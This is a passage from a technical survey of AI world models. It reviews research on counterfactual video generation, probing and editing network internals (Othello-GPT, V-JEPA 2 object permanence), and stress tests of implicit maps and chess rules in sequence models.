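The observed residual can also temporarily correct the world model, but only while the disturbance lasts. Under a constant fault, the correction raised success over the next three steps from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent. When the experimenters drew a new disturbance at every step, it changed success by between −4 and +6 points. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4–15 points, because the residual then consisted only of the model's own prediction errors. The correction does not change the network's weights, so it lasts only as long as the system keeps the residual and applies it.

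### Video models and altered patches

The repair fails when applied to the pixels of a video world model. For the boat in a uniform current, the arithmetic is exact for positions, but adding the difference between two average images to the observed frame leaves a dark imprint and a blurred second boat. When the experimenters read the boat's position back from such images, the squared error was almost six times that of a prediction that ignored the outcome. Video methods therefore need another way to keep the rest of an event fixed, and many do so only partly.

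An early approach altered a few patches of an image. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, trained a network on pairs of frames from ordinary videos. The network received the whole first frame and about 1 per cent of the second, and had to fill in the rest. To do this well, it had to infer from a few patches how everything in the scene was moving.

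A user can then invent the patches, for example by placing a patch of a cup slightly to the right of its old position and leaving a patch of the table where it was. The network fills in the rest of the frame from what it learned about how scenes move, so the cup has moved and the table has not. The calculation uses no observed outcome, so this is an interventional query despite the method's name. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023), also classes this step as an intervention.

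Another use of the same network comes closer to a counterfactual. To find out how a point moved between two real frames, the user adds a small mark to the first frame and checks where it appears in the predicted second frame. The clues about motion still come from the real second frame, so the event stays the same and only the surface of an object changes. The method can therefore measure what happened, but it doesn't show where the object would have gone after a different push.

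*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) continued this line of work. In principle, a probabilistic predictor can produce several distinct futures for one altered patch, whereas a predictor trained on squared error tends to produce a blurred average. But the argument about reshuffled noise also applies to probabilistic predictors, so ordinary video can't determine which of those futures belongs to the event that took place.

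### Editing a description of the scene

*Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (Shen, Maksutova and colleagues, 2025) presents CWMDT, a three-step system that uses text as an intermediate between the question and the video.

1. Vision networks list the objects in a frame, with the category, appearance, position, depth and outline of each. Shen and colleagues call this structured text a digital twin.
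2. A language model edits the text to match a request such as "remove the obstacle from the path", and writes out how the entries should change in later frames.
3. An image editor alters the first frame accordingly, and a video generator produces the clip from the edited frame and the text.

The system gives users a description of the scene that they can read and change. On RVEBench, a set of 519 requests about 100 videos, a language model judge scored the system 59–64 out of 100, depending on how much reasoning a request required. The best of five other video-editing methods scored 37–44. The remaining measures compare the clip with the wording of the request, look for the requested objects, or check that neighbouring frames agree. None of these scores compares the clip with what would have happened, so a high score shows only that the system carried out the request convincingly.

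When asked to replace a car with a motorcycle, Shen and colleagues' system produced three futures. In one the motorcycle follows the car's path, in another it speeds out of the picture and comes back, and in the third it corners sharply. They present this variety as an advantage, and it is useful for testing a driving system on many possible situations. But at most one of the three can be what would have happened on that road at that moment. They define the system's inputs as a single frame and a requested change, so it does not use the observed course of events. It also cannot reliably account for anything missing from the text, such as a patch of ice that the vision networks overlooked.

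### Sharing the noise between two branches

One can also keep the generator's randomness fixed instead of editing a description. A video world model uses random numbers at every step of a rollout. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes storing them, so that a second branch can start from a chosen moment with the same earlier frames and random numbers but different actions. The noise is known exactly because the model generated the first branch itself, whereas methods that edit a recorded video have to estimate which noise would have produced it.

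This prevents chance from causing differences between the two branches. Ma and colleagues would run a simulator alongside the model, rewind it to the moment of the change, and rerun it with the new action to get the true outcome, along with a mask of the regions that action affects. If the branches differ outside the mask, the model has made an error. Inside the mask, they would compare the model's frames with the simulator's. Both measurements could serve as a reward for further training.

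Ma and colleagues have run only a small illustration, in a deterministic grid world. The two branches agreed almost everywhere outside the mask when they shared noise, but with separate noise they differed there by chance, so the errors no longer stood out. Ma and colleagues have not yet reported results for a full video world model or for training with the reward. They note that the comparison fails when the camera moves with the agent, because a turn changes nearly every pixel and leaves nothing outside the mask.

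The non-identification theorem limits what shared noise can achieve alone. The stored numbers are the model's noise and need not match any gust or current in the world. Two generators that are equally good on ordinary video could pair their branches differently, like the two generators for U. The twin branch therefore shows what this particular model would have generated. A deterministic grid world can't reveal this problem because it has no hidden disturbances to get wrong. The proposed training might reduce the problem if the rewound simulator also repeats its hidden disturbances, because it would then supply the paired outcomes that ordinary video lacks.

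### Obedience to commands

Outsiders can usually only give a commercial video generator commands and judge the clips, because they can't hold the random noise constant or inspect the latent state. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tests eight systems this way. A language model writes several sequences of commands for the same starting image, and vision-language models score how faithfully each clip follows them. Some commands direct an agent, such as a vehicle or a robot, and others change the environment, for instance by making it rain.

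The eight systems averaged 57 points out of 100 for commands to the agent and 43 for commands to the environment. MiniMax, a commercial generator, did best on both, with 72 and 52. PAN, a world model built by the benchmark's own team, scored 70 and 47. WAN 2.1, a generator trained on video without actions, scored 54 and 37. The team attributes PAN's lead over WAN 2.1 to training on clips matched with actions. Runway's Gen-3, however, scored slightly higher on commands to the environment than on commands to the agent.

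The alternative clips start from the same image, but the test doesn't hold hidden conditions constant. Models also vary in how well they preserve the visible scene when they follow a command. In one published example, the commands add light rain and then heavier rain to a dry forest road. A good clip keeps the same car, road and viewpoint and changes only what rain would change. The team reports that PAN did this, while two versions of Nvidia's Cosmos altered the scene in ways that rain doesn't explain. Even a clip that shows the requested rain can be wrong about how the car would handle on a wet road.

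In another part of the benchmark, each model is given a view of a robot arm and an action, and generates the next view, which human judges compare with the real one. PAN's views matched in 56 per cent of cases, and those of the two Cosmos versions in 31 and 8 per cent. This tests whether the generated view is accurate as well as whether it follows the action. The query is still interventional, because the models are never given the result of one action before predicting the result of a different one.

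## Reading and altering a model's internal states

Outsiders can judge a commercial video generator only by its clips, but anyone who has a network's weights can also record its internal activity. Researchers train probes to read facts about the world from these recordings. They also alter the activity and check whether the output changes to match.

### How a probe works

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the household robot's latent state z records the ball in a closed box. The investigator runs the world model on thousands of scenes, some with a ball in the box and some without, and stores z for each. A small classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart from z alone. The simplest kind is a linear probe,

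p = softmax(Wz)

where W is a matrix of weights learned from the examples and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The world model's own weights stay fixed, and the investigator scores the probe on scenes it did not learn from. A nonlinear probe has a further layer between z and the answer, so it can read facts that z encodes in a more complicated way.

A probe can score highly for several reasons. If nine boxes in ten contain a ball, a probe that always predicts "ball" is right 90 per cent of the time. A network with random weights preserves much of its input, so experimenters often probe an untrained copy for comparison. A large probe may also compute the answer itself from remnants of earlier frames, in which case the score reflects the probe's abilities more than the network's.

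*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check on the last of these, a second task whose labels are random but consistent. For instance, a coin toss might assign each design of box to "ball" or "no ball", whatever the box contains. A probe can then succeed only by memorising the designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, gives the resulting measure:

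selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the ball probe scored 95 per cent and the control 60 per cent, selectivity would be 35 points. With a control score of 93 per cent, selectivity would be only 2 points, and the probe's score would be weak evidence about z.

The check assumes that a network's representations can't help a probe predict random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The paper's control task gave every distinct word a random part of speech, and a probing method that its other tests had rated the most selective still scored 74 per cent. A latent state that identifies the word, or the design of the box, already contains most of the information the control task requires.

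Even a sound probe shows only that a fact can be decoded from the latent state. The state might record the colour of the box perfectly without affecting anything the network does later. To test whether the network uses a fact, the investigator changes z until the probe reads "no ball" and then runs the predictor onwards. If the predicted view now shows the opened box as empty, the network uses the information the probe decodes. Kim lists treating probe results as evidence about planning among the field's common evaluation mistakes, because a latent state can support good predictions and still lose distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

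### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap opposing discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, each written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, without being given the board or the rules.

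After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues left out every game with a particular opening move, which removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27–29 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network. To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues altered it:

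1. They chose one square and a new state for it, for example black instead of white.
2. They changed the network's activity x in small steps, x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the mismatch between the board the probe reads and the desired board, and α is the step size.
3. They let the network compute its next layer, made the same change there, and continued to the last layer. A change at one layer alone would not hold, because later layers also draw on unaltered activity from earlier moves and partly restore the old board.
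4. They compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Judged by the new board, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 2.68 errors per case without the alteration and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Training can't have included those positions, so the network must have computed the moves from the altered board.

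*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a simpler code, which linear probes can read if they classify each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. The current player's colour changes with every move, and a linear probe for black and white can't combine ownership with whose turn it is. Using the player-relative labels, experimenters can alter the network's internal board by simple vector arithmetic. The linear probes of 2022 had failed because they classified discs by colour, so a low score on one probe is poor evidence that a network lacks a fact.

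Two further findings limit what one should infer from a readable board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the network, so a readable board does not require much computation. The 2023 study of linear representations found hints that the network has several separate mechanisms for predicting legal moves near the end of a game, so even if it uses the board in one phase of play, it may not in another.

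The finding extends to other architectures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the task, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that needs no labelled examples, and that the models' board features were very similar.

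Othello is an easy case for persistence because the network's context contains the whole list of moves, which fully determines the board. Li and colleagues still found that probes of moderate size read a square best when it had been in its current state for some time, but not too long. They interpret the decline for older states as forgetting. Their alteration is a correction only in a narrow sense, because it changes a single prediction, leaves the weights unchanged, and has to be repeated the next time the network runs.

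### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Othello-GPT predicts moves but does not pursue a goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to an agent that does, one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network with no separate predictor, and it was trained only on rewards, not on forecasting.

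Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict two things about each square of the maze: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a route the agent has not yet taken. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activity, they could steer the agent along it. These internal plans appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation before moving.

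The theorems about capable agents leave open whether an agent uses what its behaviour encodes. Changing this agent's plan changes its behaviour, which is evidence that it does. But the probes read only what the agent plans to do and what will happen to the boxes as a result. A user can't query them about arbitrary actions, so they don't show how much could be learned from the network about moves it has no reason to consider.

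### Physical plausibility in video models

Probing a video model is harder because no list of rules gives the correct state of a filmed scene. Many experimenters therefore use a cruder test of whether the model can distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones. IntPhys, a benchmark from 2019, contains matched clips in which, for example, an object passes behind a screen and either reappears or vanishes. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) measured the error in predictions by V-JEPA, Meta's video JEPA, of what each clip would show next. This error, called surprise, was reliably higher for impossible clips. Models that predicted pixels and language models with vision performed at around chance.

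*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE V2, a network trained to reconstruct hidden pixels. It and other studies found that physical information is easiest to read in the middle or later layers. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2's score on one set of paired videos rose from 52 per cent a quarter of the way through the network to 86 per cent at the last layer.

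Linear probes can detect physical information in video generators, even though training rewards these models for good pictures. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, working on a compressed version of the video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran this process backwards on existing clips of possible and impossible events, going from the compressed clip to noise and recording the model's activity at the steps between. Linear probes on the generator Wan correctly classified single clips as possible or impossible 81 per cent of the time, averaged over IntPhys and a similar benchmark, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed clips themselves scored 50 per cent, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator constructs the physical signal itself,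 and that such models encode more physics than their videos show.

They also added noise to one block of layers at a time during generation and used their probes to judge whether the resulting video looked less plausible. In Wan, noise did the most damage in roughly the first nine of 30 blocks, while the probes worked best at block 22. The place where a fact is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to where to intervene. However, they judged the damaged videos with the same kind of probe, so the intervention isn't a fully independent check on the probes' readings. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) intervenes more directly by altering VideoMAE's internal representations while the network runs, without retraining it.

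Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes the conclusion that the signal is absent from the input. When the steps are deterministic, the recorded activity a is a function of the compressed clip z and the text prompt u. Processing can't add information about whether the clip is possible, which we can call y, so

I(y; a) ≤ I(y; z, u)

where I(y; a) is the amount of information that a gives about y. If plausibility is readable inside the model, it must have been present in what went in.

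Ghorbani then found the plausibility signal in Wan's compressed clip. He measured how much each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over the clip changed from one frame to the next, and gave these numbers to a linear probe. The probe picked out the physically possible clip in 78 per cent of IntPhys pairs, whereas linear probes without this step stayed between 50 and 54 per cent. On single clips it reached only 62 per cent. This isn't strictly comparable with the other study's 81 per cent, because the two studies split their data differently and share only some of their clips. But the generator probably does make plausibility much easier to read, even if it doesn't create the signal.

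The same reasoning applies to claims that a model's internal states contain knowledge missing from its output. Ghorbani studied diffusion networks that generate human movement from a sentence, because one can calculate the physics of a moving skeleton exactly. At every step, these networks also estimate the finished movement. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final movement's balance with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the balance computed directly from the estimate. This gap suggested that the layer contained information missing from the estimate. But a carefully tuned nonlinear readout of the estimate reached 0.89, and adding the layer to it gained nothing. To check that the procedure could detect a real gain, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal worth 0.005 in the layer, and the procedure found it.

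The one exception was how fast a jumping body would fall. Adding a layer's activity raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 at that early stage, and the gain survived every control on one of the networks. By 60 per cent of the way through, the gain had shrunk to below 0.02. A network can therefore hold information that its output does not yet reflect, but comparing a simple probe of its activity with a cruder reading of its output will tend to exaggerate the difference.

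### What V-JEPA 2 keeps of a hidden ball

None of this tests whether a model keeps track of an object it can't see. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, designed a probe for that question and applied it to three sizes of V-JEPA 2 (ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest). They tested the original video version, not the one adapted for robots.

The experiment uses pairs of short rendered clips in which a ball moves along a row. The two clips are identical up to a certain moment, after which the ball continues in one and is gone in the other. They differ only within the strip along which the ball travels. The encoder receives the clip with this strip removed from that moment on, so its input shows the ball approaching but not whether it continues or disappears. The predictor fills in the latent state of the missing strip, ẑ. The encoder also processes both complete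 clips, which gives the reference states z_present and z_absent.

The readout is a choice between two answers. If ẑ is closer to z_present, the scene counts as "present", and otherwise as "absent". Xie and Alanwar repeated this for 60 scenes, with four sizes of ball and up to four distracting objects, and for every slot of 0.27 seconds. They also measured how close each decision was:

e = ( ‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖ ) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

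A positive e means "present", and zero means that the prediction is equally far from both.

A predictor with no memory would not necessarily score 50 per cent, since it might fill every gap with background or with something ball-like. As a control, Xie and Alanwar therefore used clips in which no ball ever appeared. They also calculated what a model would score if it simply copied its last view of the strip. For ViT-H, the share of scenes read as "present" was:

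| Scene | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Same, ball never shown | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same, last view copied | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Same, ball never shown | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Same, last view copied | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

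The models lost the moving ball by the second slot. They partly retained the stationary ball, averaging 41 per cent from 0.53 seconds on, but a frozen copy of the last view would have done far better. Ball size made little difference, and the largest model did no better than the smallest on a moving ball after the first few slots.

The encoder does not have this problem. A linear probe on its output detected a visible ball every time, even one with a radius of four pixels. When an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe on the part of the latent state covering the box still identified the box's contents with 91–100 per cent accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The encoder reads the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed, so this is not memory from one clip to the next. The predictor predicted that the ball would be present when the moving box opened in 5 per cent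 of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds.

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the encoder did better only because it had a trained probe, the kind of unequal comparison that Ghorbani criticises. They applied the encoder's own probe to the predictor's output, and it found the ball in the box in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none later. A new probe, trained on the predictor's output, could still tell clips with a ball from control clips at least 99 per cent of the time. The output therefore carries information about the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball in that place. A planner that compares predicted latent states with encoded images would treat the box as empty.

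### How far the result goes

The drop from 0.92 to 0.00 makes the loss look more complete than it is. In ViT-H, e moved only from +0.014 to −0.030 between the first two slots, but that was enough to flip most of the decisions. The control clips gave −0.094. Xie and Alanwar also placed each prediction on a line from the "absent" state (0) to the "present" state (1). After 2.93 seconds the moving ball was still at 0.33, compared with 0.13 for the control, so a trace of it remained but was too weak to decide the answer.

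The result also depends on how much of the picture is visible. V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90 per cent of the frame hidden, whereas the main test hides only one strip. When Xie and Alanwar hid a block of the picture throughout the clip, along with 90 per cent of the surroundings outside the ball's approach, ViT-H kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two model sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. The predictor may fill a gap from whatever is visible around it at the same instant, and use earlier frames only when little else is available. Consistent with this, showing the ball again at the end of the clip affected only the slot next to its reappearance, where "present" rose from 0.00 to 0.15. Xie and Alanwar treat this explanation as a hypothesis because some of their training experiments don't support it.

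All the main scenes came from one renderer and used a single path and speed. Nobody has run this paired test on real footage of hidden objects, so memory could last longer for natural scenes.

Other types of model show related weaknesses. VideoMAE's large version reconstructed only the biggest hidden ball, and only for 0.3 seconds. Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts video as a sequence of discrete tokens, so Xie and Alanwar could compare the probabilities it assigned to different continuations. They measured how much more probable it rated a continuation with the ball in the opened box than one without, then subtracted the same measure for clips in which the ball had left the picture just as the box closed. For a stationary box, the difference was positive, favouring the ball, in 97 per cent of scenes after one second and 87 per cent after two. For a moving box, it was positive in 53 and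 23 per cent.

Cosmos was evidently predicting a ball somewhere in the picture, not one in the box. This made it appear to remember the ball in the moving box in at least 90 per cent of scenes when the control was clips that never contained a ball. Xie and Alanwar ran Cosmos below its normal resolution and with their own reimplementation of the network, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the absolute values. V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both fail when the box moves, which is discouraging for the household robot, whose ball leaves the room in a carried box.

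### Training the predictor to keep the ball

If the encoder already supplies the information, repairing the predictor alone should be possible. Xie and Alanwar left ViT-H's encoder unchanged and trained its predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which the predictor placed the ball in the moving box rose from at most 0.05 to 1.00 for every delay up to 2.93 seconds. In clips where the ball had never been in the box or had left the picture, the share stayed at zero.

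The training clips came from the same renderer as the test, which makes a perfect score less impressive, though the score was still 0.85–0.97 with natural video as the background. But training had strongly biased the predictor towards treating hidden balls as still present. When the last frames of a clip showed that a hidden moving ball was gone, the reading from the retrained predictor was still "present" in at least 65 per cent of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. This is a poor basis for correction, because a robot using such a predictor might still predict that the ball was there after seeing the hole in the box.

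What the model keeps also depends on the training video and on which parts of it are hidden. After a further 16,000 training steps on natural video with blocks hidden throughout each clip, ViT-L kept a moving ball for 1.1–1.6 seconds but still lost a stationary one. After ViT-H's predictor was trained on clips with parts that disappeared midway, it kept the stationary ball but tended to predict that a moving ball had stopped where it was last visible. Latent prediction can therefore support persistence, but neither training method worked for both moving and stationary balls.

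### What an IntPhys score measures

The training with boxes also raised ViT-H's IntPhys score, from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent. To test whether the score rose because the predictor now keeps track of hidden objects, Xie and Alanwar trained three more versions without the box exercise. In one, objects moved normally; in another, nothing moved; and in the third, every object jumped to a random position in each frame, so that only the background persisted. They scored each version under two rules, one that always gives the model two frames of context and one that takes the lowest surprise over several context lengths.

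| ViT-H predictor | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Hidden moving ball "present" at 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Trained on moving objects | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Trained on motionless objects | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Trained on jumping objects | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

All three versions score higher than the released model, although none reliably keeps a ball in a closed box. Under the two-frame rule, the version trained on motionless objects scores within half a point of the best version. By 1.07 seconds, however, it has usually lost a moving ball, while the best version still keeps it in 88 per cent of scenes. Under the other rule, the version trained on motionless objects ties with the one trained on jumping objects. Part of the gain evidently comes from training on simple rendered scenes, and the rest depends on the scoring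 rule.

The dependence on the scoring rule may partly reflect Xie and Alanwar's implementation. Their version of the lowest-surprise rule gives the released ViT-H 70 per cent, while published scores for V-JEPA models range from 87 to 98. Their comparisons are also limited to the same 360 pairs. On IntPhys 2, a harder successor, the training with boxes made no difference, and the model stayed just above chance.

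Conversely, a model that had learned to keep track of a hidden coin did worse than chance on IntPhys, a benchmark about hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar added images of coins to footage of real open palms that then closed. Here the encoder itself lost the coin, as a probe could detect it in the encoder's output for the closed hand with only 56–59 per cent accuracy. When they trained only the predictor, it learned the shortcut of treating any hand that had once held a coin as still holding it, even when the coin had visibly gone before the hand closed. After they trained the encoder too and included clips of removed coins, the model could distinguish between a coin in the hand, a coin taken away and no coin at all, though they tested this on only eight new events. Its IntPhys score fell to between 27 and 31 per cent, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent.

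## Tests in games and maps whose rules are fully known

Board games and street maps have a complete set of rules, unlike filmed scenes. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal after any sequence of moves, and a map determines which turns are possible after any route, including routes nobody has driven. Researchers can therefore check every prediction exactly and look for the questions most likely to expose a mistake.

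A common check is to count how often a network's top prediction is a legal move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can score well on this check while holding no information about the board. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A model that names a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

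### Two tests on a small street grid

Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests, which apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Take eight intersections, with north at the top and a two-way street between each pair of neighbours:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | F | G | H |

A driver starts at A. A sequence model predicts the next turn from the turns so far, without ever receiving the map.

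The same-state test compares two histories that end in the same place. "East, east, south" and "south, east, east" both lead to G, so the driver can continue in the same ways after either one. The model should therefore allow the same continuations after both. Since such models give every turn some probability, Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed if its probability is above 1 per cent. A model that gives "east" a probability of 40 per cent after the first history and 0.5 per cent after the second fails the test for this pair.

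The different-state test compares histories that end in different places. "East" leads to B and "east, east" leads to C. Both intersections have exits to the west, east and south, so checking only the next turn cannot distinguish them. Two turns are enough, because the driver can go east twice from B but only once from C. The model should allow "east, east" after the first history and reject it after the second.

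This test measures recall, the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the model's differences that are real. Suppose an investigator checks continuations of up to two turns, and the only real difference is that "east, east" is allowed only from B. The model reproduces this difference, but it also allows "south" only from B. Recall is 100 per cent, and precision is 50 per cent because only one of the model's two differences is real.

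The same-state test is strict. For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after the first history. The pair failed if any turn in any continuation fell below the threshold after the second history.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

They applied both tests to networks trained on directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another learned from 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

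By the usual measures all three did very well. Almost every top-ranked turn was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from the last layer with 91–99 per cent accuracy. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of endpoints. The two new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Same state | Different states, precision | Different states, recall |
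|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Some of the low scores may reflect the kind of routes a network was trained on more than gaps in its map. A network trained only on shortest routes would tend to give a legal but roundabout turn a very low probability, which the tests count as a rejection. The scores also depend on the threshold below which a turn counts as rejected. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to one in a million, the random-walk network passed the same-state test for 99 per cent of states, but its recall on different states fell to 11 per cent.

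Forced detours avoid both difficulties, because the network only has to complete a legal route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the experimenters replaced the network's choice with another legal turn. They always left some way to reach the destination. The share of valid routes was:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
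| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of such routes would contain one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was probably enough to make this network fail in most cases.

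Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the predictions implied. They kept every intersection in its true position and fed in 6,400 routes generated by a network. They drew the real streets that a route followed, and when it took a turn that does not exist, they added whichever street let the route continue longest. The map from the random-walk network had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they instead put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's mistakes were not isolated.

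The drawing is only an illustration, since a different procedure would add different streets. About 2,000 of the 6,400 routes could not fit into the map.

### Chess games chosen to cause mistakes

Another way to avoid a threshold is to look for counterexamples. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so one illegal move shows that a model is unsound.

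Researchers trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on lists of chess moves. Three training sets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three were 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on at least 8 million games chose legal moves 99.75–99.98 per cent of the time.

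The search for counterexamples plays White against the network:

1. The game starts from a ten-move opening in the network's own training data.
2. For each legal White move, the search program finds the illegal reply to which the network gives the highest probability.
3. The program plays the White move for which that probability is greatest.
4. The network replies with its top-ranked move. If the reply is illegal, the search has succeeded, and otherwise it returns to the second step.

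Balogh and Jelasity ran the search from 1,000 openings for each network, and also tried an opponent that chose legal moves at random. For networks trained in the standard way, to predict the next symbol, the share of games that ended in an error was:

| Training games | Random opponent | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 97.2% |
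| 16 million human | 10.7% | about 39% |

These figures also include games that the network wrongly predicted were over. For the 10 million random games, such errors accounted for about half of the search's successes.

The network trained on human games seems much more reliable, but the games used to test it also opened with moves from human games. When each game instead began with 60 random legal moves, the search succeeded in 86 per cent of games. The rules of chess are the same in unfamiliar positions, so the network can't have learned them in a general form.

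Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks on the full set of legal moves in each position, whereas the standard method uses only the move that was played. With 10 million random games, this raised the average length of a game against the search from 52 moves to 81. But many of these networks suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum game length in the training data, even though no rule of chess changes at that point.

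Probe results from the chess networks complicate the findings about Othello-GPT, the game-playing network whose predicted moves changed when experimenters altered its internal representation of the board. A probe can evidently read the board from a network that still predicts illegal moves. Linear probes on the last layer of the larger standard chess networks identified 96–97 per cent of squares correctly. Training the network and the probe together raised this to almost 100 per cent, but the search for illegal moves still succeeded in 98 per cent of games for the network trained on 10 million random games.

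A second kind of attack chose White's moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. Against the standard network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54 per cent of games, less often than an opponent playing at random did. If a mistaken board caused the network's errors, its illegal moves should usually have been legal on that board, but only 14 per cent of them were.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of these networks the board read by the probe plays no causal part in choosing moves. Their evidence is narrower than that, because they probed only the last layer and did not alter the network's activity. A network might already have used the board in an earlier layer. They also found that the direction of change that would most affect the probe was almost at right angles to the one that would most affect the next move, but in a space of 768 dimensions two unrelated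 directions are nearly always close to a right angle.

### Orbits and forces

A network may hold a coherent model of its world that does not show in the predictions it was trained to make. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how a trained network learns a new task from a few examples. If the network has organised its knowledge around the true state of the world, it should easily learn other quantities that depend on that state.

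Their main example comes from astronomy. Kepler described the orbits of planets accurately, and Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, until it predicted new positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

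F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. After training on the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly.

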